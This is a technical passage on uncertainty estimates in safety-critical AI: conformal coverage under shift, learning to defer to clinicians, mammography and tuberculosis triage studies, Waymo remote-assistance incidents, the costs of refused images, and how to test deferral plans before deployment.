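Pooling labelled data from many sites controls error on average but not at every site. Shahid tested this in *When Calibration Fails the Vulnerable Hospital* with brain tumour scans of 1,251 patients from 20 institutions. A single threshold for all 20 missed more tumour than the target allowed at 40 percent of the institutions, and the worst exceeded the target by 7.8 percentage points. *Model-Agnostic Uncertainty-Aware Semantic Segmentation with Conformal Risk Guarantees for Scene Understanding* reports that shift also weakened conformal risk control on street images, and therefore recommends continuous monitoring and recalibration for navigation systems.

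### Classes that the sets miss after a shift

Overall set coverage can look acceptable after a shift even when coverage for some classes has fallen almost to zero. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, calibrated three families of vision-language models on ImageNet photographs, with a target of 90 percent, and tested them on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings of the same thousand classes. Overall set coverage was about 86 percent for all three, but coverage was below 70 percent in 10 to 12 percent of classes and about zero in the worst class. With 50 drawings per class, chance would almost never produce coverage below 70 percent.

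Overall coverage stayed high because the sets nearly always contained the correct answer when the model's top answer was right. When the top answer was wrong, they contained the correct one only 65 to 75 percent of the time. Classes that the models found hard to recognise in drawings therefore had the lowest coverage. A team could not have identified these classes in advance from the measures the researchers tried, because accuracy and confidence on photographs of a class were almost unrelated to its coverage on drawings.

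The table shows the repairs they tested on one of the models, CLIP.

| Method | Set coverage, all drawings | Set coverage, worst class | Average answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One cutoff, from photographs | 86% | 0% | 27 |
| A cutoff per class, from photographs | 87% | 0% | 45 |
| Cutoffs for groups of similar classes, from photographs | 83% | 0% | 30 |
| Scores adjusted with unlabelled drawings | 90% | 0% | 28 |
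| A cutoff per class, from labelled drawings | 91% | 75% | 39 |

Adjusting with unlabelled drawings restored overall coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class, so a team that checked only the overall figure would have thought the problem was solved. Raising the target to 99.9 percent increased the worst class's coverage to only 31 percent, with an average of 453 answers per set. Larger models were more accurate, but about as many classes had coverage below 70 percent.

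These are benchmark images, but a similar failure appears in dermatology. In *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026), a medical model sorted skin lesions from an external collection into seven diagnoses. The prediction sets included the correct diagnosis for about 91 percent of lesions overall, but for only 21 percent of those in a group of precancerous lesions and early cancers. Using a separate cutoff for each diagnosis raised the group's coverage to 97 percent. The resulting sets were probably very large, since the same approach produced sets averaging 6.2 of the seven diagnoses on the original collection.

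### Why useful sets need new labels

A prediction set that contains every possible answer is always valid, so a useful method must also keep its sets small. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that labelled old data and unlabelled new inputs are not enough to achieve both if the inputs and their relation to the answers can both change without restriction.

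The proof compares two settings that can't be told apart without new labels. For example, two clinics might see patients with identical-looking skin lesions, including some of an unusual kind. The unusual lesions are all harmless at the first clinic, but many at the second are melanomas, to which the model gives a low probability. A method without labels from either clinic must treat both the same way. To reach the coverage target for melanoma at the second clinic, it has to include melanoma in many of the prediction sets for unusual lesions, which makes the sets at the first clinic larger than necessary. More unlabelled images would not help, because the images from the two clinics look the same.

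The result does not apply when a team can justify a narrower assumption. Under label shift, for example, sick patients look as they did before, so separate cutoffs from old data remain valid. Without such an assumption, old cutoffs may or may not work. Han and colleagues found that separate cutoffs raised set coverage in the worst class from 39 to 67 percent on corrupted photographs. When they moved an action-recognition model to another dataset, coverage in the worst class stayed at about zero. In a shift from sketches to photographs, coverage improved in the worst class, but average coverage in the weakest tenth of classes fell from 87 to 78 percent and the sets nearly tripled in size.

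They also calculate that, with 60 classes, a team needs at least 74 labelled cases of each class before the prediction sets can exclude that class, or 4,440 cases in total. This assumes a target of 90 percent coverage in every class and 95 percent certainty of reaching it in all of them at once. If the labels come from ordinary patients and one disease affects 1 percent of them, the team would have to label about 7,400 patients to find 74 with that disease. Halving the permitted error in the cutoffs takes about four times as many labels.

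### Deferral changes the distribution

If a team acts only when the prediction set contains one answer and defers otherwise, its error rate on the cases where it acts can be higher than expected, because the guarantee covers the average over all cases, not this selected group. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sets miss the correct answer, and 500 of the 1,000 contain a single answer. Small sets are the most likely to miss, so all 50 misses could be among those 500, for an error rate of 10 percent instead of the expected 5 percent.

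The discrepancy can be much larger. Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery dataset in which the error allowance was 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of the prediction sets containing only the label "active" were wrong. They calibrate each selected case only on old cases that the same rule would have selected in its place, which are still exchangeable with the new case given the selection.

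Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* applies this idea to medicine in a method named StratCP, which works in two stages:

1. Choose the patients to act on. For each patient, the method compares the model's score with the scores of labelled patients and estimates how easily a wrong diagnosis could have scored as high. It then selects patients so that the expected share of wrong diagnoses among them stays below a limit, such as 5 percent.
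2. Calculate prediction sets for the deferred patients. The method applies the same selection rule to the labelled patients, keeps only those it would also have deferred, and takes the cutoff from their scores.

The second stage is necessary because deferred patients are harder to diagnose than average, so a cutoff based on all patients would be too low for them.

In tests on brain tumours, the researchers used StratCP to select patients whose tumours had a mutation in the IDH gene, which affects diagnosis and treatment. With an error limit of 5 percent, 4.6 percent of StratCP's selections were wrong, compared with 9.6 percent for standard conformal prediction. Jin, Moon and Zitnik explain in *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* that the standard method acted whenever its prediction set contained one answer. Across 39 eye conditions, both methods stayed within the limit, with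 error rates of 4.8 percent for StratCP and 4.0 percent for the standard method, but StratCP acted on about 119 patients instead of 98. In a version for health records, also titled *Act or Defer*, the gains were largest for rarer and more serious conditions.

StratCP needs labelled patients from the setting in which it will operate, so it corrects for the shift that deferral causes but not for a new scanner or disease. A team must repeat the calibration whenever it changes the deferral rule. If the rule defers few patients, the team will need many labelled patients to find enough that match the deferred ones.

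### What a safety claim can say

A hospital that has followed the procedure correctly could write, "On average, at least 95 percent of the sets contain the correct diagnosis, if new patients are exchangeable with the 999 patients from this hospital on whom we calibrated the system," but it would need more support for any stronger claim.

| Claim | What it requires |
|---|---|
| At least 95 percent for each diagnosis | A cutoff for each diagnosis and enough labelled patients who have it |
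| At least 95 percent after a change in the mix of patients | Evidence that only the mix changed, and accurate weights |
| A stated minimum after a small, unknown shift | A justified upper limit on the distance between old and new data |
| At most 5 percent of the diagnoses acted on are wrong, on average | A selection rule that controls this error, and labelled patients from the same setting |

The hospital cannot claim that a particular patient's set has a 95 percent chance of being right. Jin and Ren note that a method that produces intervals of finite length can guarantee this for every patient only if it makes assumptions about the data. The hospital also cannot claim 95 percent coverage under unanticipated shifts, because the proof assumes that there are none.

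A small labelled sample can show that a coverage claim is false. If prediction sets include the true diagnosis 95 percent of the time, 100 new patients should produce about five misses, and 11 or more would occur only 1 or 2 percent of the time. A sample this small is little help in checking coverage for rare diagnoses, whose misses need to be counted separately. The retinal-vessel study recommends treating a guarantee from another site as unverified until the team has shown that the new images resemble the old ones or has recalibrated on labelled images from the new site. Recalibration is safer, because diagnostic criteria may have changed even if the images are similar.

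## Handing uncertain cases to people

Abstention rules and prediction sets both leave some cases to a person, and the calculations so far have mostly assumed that this person has a fixed error rate. But reviewers are more accurate on some cases than on others. They also get tired, and they may decide differently when they know that a model has declined to answer. A team that hands cases over needs to know how accurate its reviewers will be on those cases and how many they can handle.

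### Comparing the model with the person

Learning to defer is a family of methods that estimate, for each case, whether the model or a person is more likely to be right, and assign the case accordingly. *Predict Responsibly* (2017) introduced the approach. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved what the best rule is when all errors are equally bad and the person's time is free. The system should hand over case x if

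$$p_{\text{person}}(x)\;\ge\;p_{\text{model}}(x)$$

where the two terms are the probabilities that the person's answer and the model's answer are correct. If an error costs $C_e$ and the person's time costs c, the person has to be better by a margin:

$$p_{\text{person}}(x)-p_{\text{model}}(x)\;>\;\frac{c}{C_e}$$

With the earlier costs of 20 for an error and 0.4 for the reviewer's time, the margin is 0.02. The table compares this rule with a confidence threshold of 0.95 on four invented scans.

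| Scan | Model right | Radiologist right | Threshold alone | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.97 | 0.98 | Model | Model |
| Faint fracture | 0.96 | 0.99 | Model | Radiologist |
| Unusual anatomy | 0.80 | 0.95 | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Grainy image | 0.80 | 0.78 | Radiologist | Model |

The rules give different results for the faint fracture, where the model is confident but a radiologist would do better, and for the grainy image, where the radiologist would do no better than the model. If the radiologist were right on 97 percent of every kind of scan, the comparison would reduce to Chow's rule with its threshold of 0.95. Learning to defer therefore improves on Chow's rule only if the person's accuracy varies from case to case in a way the system can predict. It often varies, partly because people have information the model lacks, such as what the patient told the nurse.

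The simplest way to build such a system is to train the classifier first, then train a second model to predict when the person will be right, and compare the two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag instead train both parts together by adding "defer" to the list of possible answers. The loss on each training case is

$$-\log s_y(x)\;-\;\mathbb{1}[\text{person correct}]\,\log s_{\text{defer}}(x)$$

where s_y is the network's score for the correct answer and s_defer its score for deferring. The first term is ordinary log loss. The second rewards deferral, but only on cases that the person got right.

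Joint training helps most when the model is too simple to learn everything. In one example, the data contain two groups, and the expert classifies the first perfectly. A linear classifier fits neither group well if it must fit both, but it can do well on the second if it ignores the first. This specialisation is a risk in a safety-critical system, because the model never learns the cases it hands over and is a poor substitute when no expert is available.

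The scores from joint training also need converting before anyone uses them as confidence. At the best solution, s_defer equals p_person/(1 + p_person), and the score for each answer is that answer's probability divided by the same 1 + p_person. For the scan with unusual anatomy, the network would give its preferred answer a score of 0.80/1.95 = 0.41 and deferral a score of 0.95/1.95 = 0.49. A team that read 0.41 as the model's confidence would think it about half as reliable as it is. To recover the correct value, the team would calculate p_person = s_defer/(1 − s_defer) and multiply the answer's score by 1 + p_person. If s_defer exceeds one half, the formula gives a p_person above 1, which suggests that the network has not learned the person's accuracy properly.

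### When the person's accuracy falls too

A shift that makes the model less accurate can make the person less accurate too. Fog hides a pedestrian from a remote operator watching the car's video. When COVID-19 appeared, radiologists had no experience of it, just as the models had not been trained on it.

Learning to defer gives a case to the model or the person, whichever is more likely to be right, even when both are unreliable. Suppose that on a group of doubtful cases the model is normally right 90 percent of the time and the person 97 percent, but in fog these figures drop to 70 and 75 percent. The cases still go to the person, who now gets a quarter of them wrong. If the person's accuracy dropped to 68 percent, the cases would go back to the model, which is only slightly more accurate. A team should therefore also set a minimum accuracy below which the system uses an automatic fallback.

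The system also has to detect any drop in the person's accuracy. It learned to predict that accuracy from past cases, so after a shift its estimate can be too high by as much as the model's own confidence.

A human reviewer's accuracy can change over a working session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study in which 197 radiologists read mammograms at workshops. The radiologists correctly cleared 83 percent of healthy cases in early-morning readings, but only 72 percent in late-morning readings. Mou and colleagues built a deferral system that accounts for how far the session has progressed and whether the person's recent answers were right. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist whose accuracy fell during each day. The system gave more cases to the model as the radiologist tired, and its average AUROC was 0.836, compared with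 0.792 for a system that ignored time. The researchers exaggerated the fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

Most of the benefit came from learning the usual daily pattern. In a test on photographs, with accuracy curves taken from real annotators, the system gained between 0.9 and 3.3 percentage points of accuracy, and withholding all feedback on recent answers lowered its accuracy by at most 0.4 points. Feedback helped more when the simulated annotator's accuracy dropped unexpectedly, but it still added no more than 0.6 points.

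The system also gets feedback on a person's accuracy only from the cases it defers, so if it stops deferring to a tired radiologist, it cannot detect when the radiologist recovers. Mou and colleagues suggest still deferring an occasional case to check.

### How CoDoC chooses cases

Many hospitals buy diagnostic models they are not allowed to change, which rules out joint training. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022) built a separate deferral system, CoDoC, for this situation in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, and published the final version in *Nature Medicine* in 2023. For each past case, CoDoC needs the model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's reading, and the truth as established by a biopsy or other follow-up (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*), but it never uses the images.

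CoDoC learns where to defer as follows:

1. Fix the score above which the model's answer counts as "disease".
2. Estimate how the scores are distributed in four groups of past patients: sick patients whom the clinician flagged, sick patients whom the clinician missed, healthy patients whom the clinician flagged, and healthy patients whom the clinician cleared.
3. Smooth the four distributions, because a small sample leaves gaps and spikes.
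4. At each score, calculate whether using the clinician's answer instead of the model's would raise a weighted average of sensitivity (the share of sick patients flagged) and specificity (the share of healthy patients cleared).
5. Defer at the scores where it would.

The invented figures below show the calculation for 10,000 women, 100 of whom have breast cancer. The model classifies scores of 0.5 and above as cancer.

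| Score | Cancers (flagged by clinician) | Healthy women (flagged by clinician) | Sensitivity if deferred | Specificity if deferred | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 5 (2) | 8,000 (240) | +2 points | −2.4 points | Model |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 15 (10) | 1,500 (90) | +10 points | −0.9 points | Clinician |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 20 (18) | 350 (50) | −2 points | +3.0 points | Clinician |
| Above 0.8 | 60 (54) | 50 (20) | −6 points | +0.3 points | Model |

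The model alone finds 80 cancers and the clinician alone finds 84, each with 400 false alarms. Together they find 88 with only 190 false alarms, and the clinician reads 19 percent of the mammograms. They can do better together because they make different mistakes.

Giving sensitivity and specificity equal weight makes one missed cancer count as much as 99 false alarms, because there are 99 healthy women for every woman with cancer. If a missed cancer counted as much as 200 false alarms, the clinician would also read the cases with the lowest scores, and the model would decide those scoring between 0.5 and 0.8.

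#### Results on historic mammograms

In the UK, two radiologists read each mammogram, and a further opinion can settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues tuned CoDoC on British screening data and tested it on 25,856 other women, 414 of whom had a cancer diagnosis within 39 months. Compared with double reading, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25 percent at the same false-negative rate and cut readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7. The reduction in false positives appears slightly smaller in the 2022 preprint, which gives more detailed figures. Specificity rose from 96.1 to 96.9 percent, so false positives fell from 3.9 to 3.1 percent of healthy women, or by about a fifth.

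The researchers also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that use chest X-rays to select people for tuberculosis testing, on data from nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka. It improved specificity by 1.7 to 5 percentage points for three of the systems but gave no advantage for the two most accurate. To check whether a better rule might have helped, they let CoDoC choose up to ten separate score ranges and fitted it directly to the test data, which gives an unrealistically good result. Even then, deferral offered almost no improvement, because the radiologists were not clearly better than the model at any score.

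CoDoC worked at a new site when it had labelled cases from there. The model was less accurate at a US screening centre whose patients were not in its training data. The researchers tuned the deferral rule on 8,783 local cases, including 139 cancers. With the new rule, the centre would have called back 96 women per 1,000 instead of 127 while finding as many cancers as its radiologists had.

A team has no such cases from an unanticipated shift. Because CoDoC relies only on the score, it cannot distinguish a clear tumour that scores 0.99 from an unfamiliar artefact with the same score, and it would leave both to the model. If a new scanner lowered all the scores, some women's scores would fall from the range that a clinician reviews into the range that nobody reviews. A detector for unfamiliar inputs would have to catch these cases.

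### Leaving mammograms to the model

Another way to choose cases is to use a separate estimate of the model's uncertainty. The Radiological Society of North America's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* describes a 2025 study by Sarah Verboom and colleagues on 41,469 Dutch screening exams. Their model produced both a probability of cancer and a measure of how uncertain that probability was, based on entropy in the most suspicious region of the image. When uncertainty was low, the model's decision to clear the woman or call her back for more tests stood. Two radiologists read the remaining exams. The researchers set the thresholds using exams from half of the women and tested them on exams from the other half.

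A trial of 31,301 women in Spain went further by testing a rule on them as they came in for screening. Esperanza Elías-Cabot and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in March 2026, and Allegretto reports them in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*. Exams that the software classified as low risk counted as normal without a radiologist reading them, and two radiologists read the others with the software's help. France's Institut national du cancer notes that the trial was paired, meaning that every exam also went through standard double reading, so both strategies were tested on the same women.

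The table compares each strategy with double reading.

| Study | What the model decides alone | Reduction in reading | Recalls per 1,000 | Cancers found per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dvijotham and colleagues, UK | Very low and very high scores | 66% | 48 → 41 | Unchanged |
| RSNA, Netherlands | Exams with a certain result | 38% | 23.9 → 23.6 | 6.7 → 6.6 |
| Allegretto, Spain | Low-risk exams | 64% | 48 → 55 | 6.3 → 7.3 |

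In Spain, there were seven more recalls and one more cancer found per 1,000 women, and about 13 percent of recalled women had cancer under either strategy. Leaving exams unread cannot find extra cancers, so the gain must have come from the help radiologists received with the remaining exams. That gain may hide a few cancers missed among the unread exams. Both increases occurred with ordinary digital mammograms. With tomosynthesis, which builds a three-dimensional image, both rates stayed about the same.

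The Dutch model was more accurate on exams where its uncertainty was low, with an AUROC of 0.96 compared with 0.87 on the others. On those low-uncertainty exams it found 85.4 percent of cancers, while two radiologists found 88.9 percent. Those exams included fewer than 80 cancers, so the difference is about three women, too few to show which is better. The model would also have made 19 percent of the recall decisions without a radiologist. Verboom told AJMC (2025), a US medical publisher, that the figures would not apply exactly to countries such as the United States, where usually only one radiologist reads each exam.

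A screening programme can also reduce human reading without removing it. ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* describes a Swedish randomised trial in which one radiologist read each low-risk exam and two read each high-risk one. Over the next two years, 1.55 women per 1,000 developed a cancer between screenings, compared with 1.76 under standard double reading. Keeping one reader for low-risk exams saves less time than the Spanish approach, but it offers some protection against unanticipated shifts, because a radiologist would still see the images if a software update or a new scanner made the model classify tumours as low risk.

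### How clinicians respond when a model abstains

Estimates based on historic readings assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction*, a University of Michigan study of 259 clinicians from nine US states. Each clinician read nine real cases of acute respiratory failure, judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had contributed, and chose treatments. A patient could have any combination of the three diseases, or none.

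The clinicians saw the first three cases without AI. For the other six, 125 clinicians saw all of a model's predictions. The other 134 saw the same predictions, except that the message "the model defers to you" replaced the unreliable ones. The researchers chose the unreliable predictions by hand, not with an uncertainty estimate. They picked 28 of the model's 135 predictions, which were right only 10 percent of the time on average. The results below cover only those 28, so they show the effect of abstention when it almost always hides a wrong answer.

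| | No AI | Mostly wrong predictions shown | AI abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Correct treatment decisions | 64% | 53% | 58% |
| Disease present but missed | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Disease absent but diagnosed | 27% | 43% | 21% |

Wrong predictions lowered diagnostic accuracy by ten points, and hiding them restored most of the lost accuracy. But clinicians made different mistakes when the AI abstained than when there was no AI. They missed 18 percent more diagnoses (46 percent instead of 39) and 35 percent more treatments, but diagnosed fewer diseases that patients did not have. The increase in missed treatments was statistically significant, but the increase in missed diagnoses was not.

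The overall accuracy of 64 percent does not show how much this may matter. Consider 100 judgements with the disease present and 100 with it absent, using the earlier costs of 100 for a missed disease and 5 for a false alarm. Without AI, the total cost is 39 × 100 + 27 × 5 = 4,035. It is 4,615 when clinicians see the wrong predictions and 4,705 when the AI abstains. The last two figures are too uncertain to rank, so at these costs the experiment gives no evidence that abstaining was better than showing the wrong predictions.

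Jabbour and colleagues offer several explanations. Clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the disease was absent, although all had passed a test question stating that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may have drawn attention to the other diseases. Clinicians also rated cases as slightly harder when the AI abstained. The experiment cannot separate these causes, and because it was an online survey, it lacked the pressure of a real ward. Still, a team that estimates the benefit of deferral should measure its reviewers' performance with the deferral message on the screen.

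On the 107 cases where the model's predictions were more reliable and it kept showing them, clinicians' accuracy rose from 80 percent without AI to 85 or 86 percent with it, whether or not the AI abstained on other cases.

### A wrong answer to a good question

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo robotaxi met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended, so the law required traffic to stop. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also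 passed the bus, four of them before the agent's answer took effect, but there was no crash.

The NTSB had not determined the probable cause when it published this account in March 2026, and it did not explain why the agent answered no. Waymo's confidence scores are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the car sent the question because its confidence was low, or what it would have done without an answer. The sources show that the car had stopped correctly, that the handover worked technically, and that the person's answer was wrong. Waymo had announced a recall over this kind of violation a month earlier.

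Learning to defer, in its basic form, replaces the model's answer with the person's. A safer design treats the person's answer as further evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that a car's calibrated estimate gives a 70 percent chance that a bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95 percent of the time. An agent's "no" divides the odds by 0.95/0.05 = 19, from 7:3 to about 0.12, which still leaves an 11 percent chance. If passing a loading bus is 100 times as bad as waiting, the car should move only when that chance is below 1 percent. A second agent's "no" would reduce it to 0.6 percent, but only if the two agents' errors are independent. If both see the same unclear video, they may well make the same mistake.

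### When many cases arrive at once

Requests for help can also come in faster than people can answer them. On a Saturday in December 2025, a power failure darkened traffic lights across San Francisco. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a person to confirm first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. The outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed responses, which added to the congestion. Fortune reported that some cars stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

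Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software, because Waymo could not help so many cars at once. Koopman also thought Waymo should have suspended the service sooner.

Waymo has not published the number of requests or agents, but invented figures show how quickly such a backlog can form. If 1,000 cars each send two requests an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds to answer, the work adds up to

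$$\frac{1{,}000\times 2\times 30\ \text{seconds}}{3{,}600\ \text{seconds}}\approx 17\ \text{agents}$$

who are busy all the time. Seventeen agents would not be enough even on a normal day, because requests arrive irregularly. By a standard queueing formula, cars would wait about 80 seconds on average for an agent. With 20 agents, the average wait would be about 3 seconds.

If a shared shift, such as a power failure, multiplies the requests by ten, the same calculation gives 167 agents. With only 25 on duty, the company can answer 3,000 requests an hour, or three per car. Each car then repeatedly drives for about two and a half minutes, waits 17 minutes for an agent, and gets an answer half a minute later. At any moment, about 875 of the 1,000 cars are standing still.

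Staffing for an average day therefore fails when uncertainty estimates correctly flag many cases at once. Each car's request for help may be justified, but together the waiting cars still block the city's streets. The same problem develops more slowly in hospitals, for example when a system like the one for thyroid images starts sending most cases to a radiologist. A radiologist reading several times as many images in the same hours will spend less time on each, which may lower the accuracy that justified the handover.

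One remedy is to answer a question once for many cases. If an operator confirms that a district has lost power, every car there can treat dark signals as four-way stops without asking. Waymo says it is giving its cars more information about regional outages so that they can cross such intersections "more decisively". Sharing answers reduces the load on operators, but a mistake would affect every car that relies on the answer. The shared answer should therefore cover only what somebody has checked. An operator who confirms a power failure has not confirmed that any particular intersection is clear.

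### What refusals cost the people affected

Developers can overlook the burden of a refusal when it falls on someone else. Emma Beede and colleagues at Google observed 11 clinics in Thailand for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2020). Nurses there photographed the eyes of people with diabetes, and a model checked the photographs for retinopathy, a complication that can cause blindness. To avoid errors, the system refused any image that was not clear enough. It refused 21 percent of 1,838 images in the first six months, partly because many clinics had no room that nurses could darken.

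A refusal meant the patient had to see a specialist at a hospital on another day, which could require a long journey and time off work. Nurses were frustrated when a refused image looked healthy to them, and some spent time retaking photographs. Google later had eye specialists review refused images together with the patient's records before anyone had to travel.

Refusals can also do more harm than good. Suppose that a model refuses to answer for 1,000 patients and refers them elsewhere, 50 of them have the disease, and 30 percent never make the journey. About 15 cases then go undetected. If the model would have missed 10 of the 50 by answering on the poor images, refusing leaves about five more cases undetected. These figures are invented, but a clinic can replace them with its own by counting how many referred patients arrive.

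### Checks for a deferral plan

A team can make the following checks before it relies on people to handle uncertain cases.

1. Find out whether deferral can help at all. On past cases with both a model's score and a person's answer, fit the most flexible deferral rule possible and score it on the same cases. If even this rule barely beats the model, deferring by confidence will not improve accuracy.
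2. Measure reviewers on the cases they will receive, using the real screen and the real deferral message. One way is to mix cases with known answers into their normal work. About 300 such cases without an error would support a claim that the error rate is below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.
3. Count missed dangers and false alarms separately, and weigh them by their costs.
4. Check what reviewers can see when the model is uncertain. If fog, glare or a faulty sensor degrades the only image they receive, provide another source, such as a second camera or the patient's history.
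5. Decide which actions one person's answer may trigger. Staying stopped at a school bus can follow from a single answer, while driving past it should need stronger evidence.
6. Rehearse a shared shift by sending ten times the usual number of requests, and record how long the slowest answers take as well as the average. Set a time limit after which the automatic fallback takes over, and a queue length at which the operator stops sending out more cars or accepting more patients.
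7. Follow a sample of deferred cases to the end. A case that leaves the model's queue may still be waiting in someone else's, and a patient who never reaches the specialist has not received a second opinion.

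## Testing uncertainty estimates before deployment

Whoever approves a system with a deferral plan needs evidence that the model's confidence will trigger deferral when it should. Tests can provide that evidence for the sites, devices and disturbances they include, but much less for any others, so the choice of tests determines what a team can claim about the system.

### Fixing the system and the pass criteria

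Before the final test, the team should freeze everything that affects a decision. That includes the network's weights, the temperature, the deferral threshold, any detector for unfamiliar inputs and, for a language model, the prompt. The team should also write down which test data and measures it will use and what results would count as a pass.

Suppose a team requires selective risk below 2 percent at a threshold of 0.95, with coverage of at least 50 percent. The risk requirement should apply to the upper 95 percent confidence limit on the risk, not the measured rate. With 15 errors among 1,000 answered cases, the measured rate is 1.5 percent but the upper limit is 2.3 percent, so the system fails. With 12 errors, the upper limit is 1.9 percent, so the system meets the risk requirement.

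The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the United States, recommends this approach in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. It says manufacturers should set their success criteria in advance, keep the test data hidden from the developers, and avoid changing the model after seeing the results. It also asks manufacturers to state which version they tested and how it differs from the one on sale.

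Fixing the criteria before testing prevents a system from passing only because someone chose the threshold or the measure after seeing the results. Teams can still get a false pass by repeating the test. A model whose true selective risk is exactly 2 percent has about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. If a team tests 20 such models on fresh samples, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. The team should log every run, including the failures, and report the total.

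### Reporting results by subgroup

The final test should report calibration, selective risk and coverage for each important group of cases as well as overall. These are invented results for a hospital with two scanners.

| Scanner | Cases | Coverage | Errors among answered cases | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 800 | 70% | 6 of 560 | 1.1% |
| New | 200 | 20% | 4 of 40 | 10% |
| Both | 1,000 | 60% | 10 of 600 | 1.7% |

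The new scanner's images make up only 7 percent of the answered cases, so they barely affect the overall risk. Coverage matters as much as risk, because even if the system had made no errors on these images, it would still have sent four in five of them to a radiologist, and the hospital would need to know that before planning its staffing.

The FDA suggests analyzing subgroups by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease, clinical site and equipment, among others. It does not expect a statistically conclusive result for each subgroup unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about it. This is realistic, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty. With 4 errors in 40 cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the new scanner's error rate runs from about 3 to 24 percent.

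A team can hide a bad subgroup by merging it with a good one after seeing the results, so the written plan should list the groups. A quality filter can also hide poor performance, even unintentionally. The FDA compares two hypothetical skin-disease apps that use the same diagnostic model, but one rejects more photographs as poor. That app will probably look more accurate, because some of the rejected photographs were good pictures of difficult cases. The FDA recommends checking how many cases the filter removes and recalculating the results with all of them counted as errors. If a filter removes 100 of 1,000 images and the model makes 18 errors on the rest, the reported error rate is 2 percent, but the worst case is 118 errors in 1,000, or 11.8 percent. For a selective system, the simplest honest approach is to count every removed image as a deferral, which lowers coverage.

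### Holding out whole sites, devices and periods

Many developers split their data at random into training and test sets. Both sets then contain images from the same hospitals and scanners, and perhaps the same patients, so the test cannot show how reliable the uncertainty estimates would be at a new hospital. To test that, developers have to keep all the data from some hospitals out of training, recalibration and threshold setting.

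*Shifts 2.0* shows how to do this for brain scans of people with multiple sclerosis. It uses scans from four locations in France and the Netherlands for training and ordinary testing, scans from Ljubljana as a shifted development set, and scans from Lausanne for the final test. No patient appears in more than one part of the data. Moving to a new location lowered the models' scores for outlining lesions by more than 10 percent.

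The organisers mix familiar and shifted scans in each evaluation. They then replace the model's predictions with the correct answers, starting with the most uncertain, and plot the error that remains. The area under this error-retention curve is small if the model makes few errors or if it is most uncertain where it is wrong. In the opening worked example, the area grows from about 0.048 before the shift to 0.117 after it. A single score makes models easy to rank, but a more accurate model with worse uncertainty estimates can get a better score, so a safety team should also assess accuracy and uncertainty estimates separately.

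Devices and periods also need to be held out for testing. A team can train on data up to the end of one year and test on the next, which exposes problems caused by scanner upgrades, new record codes or changes in treatment. But one held-out year contains only one winter, so it is weak evidence of how the system will perform across flu seasons.

Held-out sites lose their value when information about them leaks into development. This happens when a team standardises image brightness using all the hospitals together, fits the temperature on the held-out hospital because its results looked poor, or reuses that hospital to choose between versions of the model. Another common design rotates the held-out site, so that ten hospitals yield ten models, each tested on the hospital left out of its training data. This tests the training procedure well, but the team usually deploys an eleventh model trained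 on all ten hospitals, and that model has not been tested on any held-out site.

### Stress tests of increasing strength

A stress test degrades the inputs in steps and measures whether the system stops answering before its answers become unreliable. The table shows invented results for a camera system with a threshold of 0.95, tested on 1,000 images at each strength of simulated fog.

| Fog | Accuracy on all images | Coverage | Errors let through | Selective risk |
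|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 80% | 8 | 1.0% |
| Light | 86% | 68% | 10 | 1.5% |
| Medium | 72% | 45% | 18 | 4.0% |
| Heavy | 50% | 12% | 18 | 15% |

Coverage falls as the fog thickens, as it should, but not fast enough. If the limit on selective risk is 2 percent, the tests support operation in light fog only, and something else, such as a visibility sensor, should trigger the fallback in thicker fog. The last row also shows overconfidence, because a calibrated model would get at most about 5 percent of its answers with confidence above 0.95 wrong.

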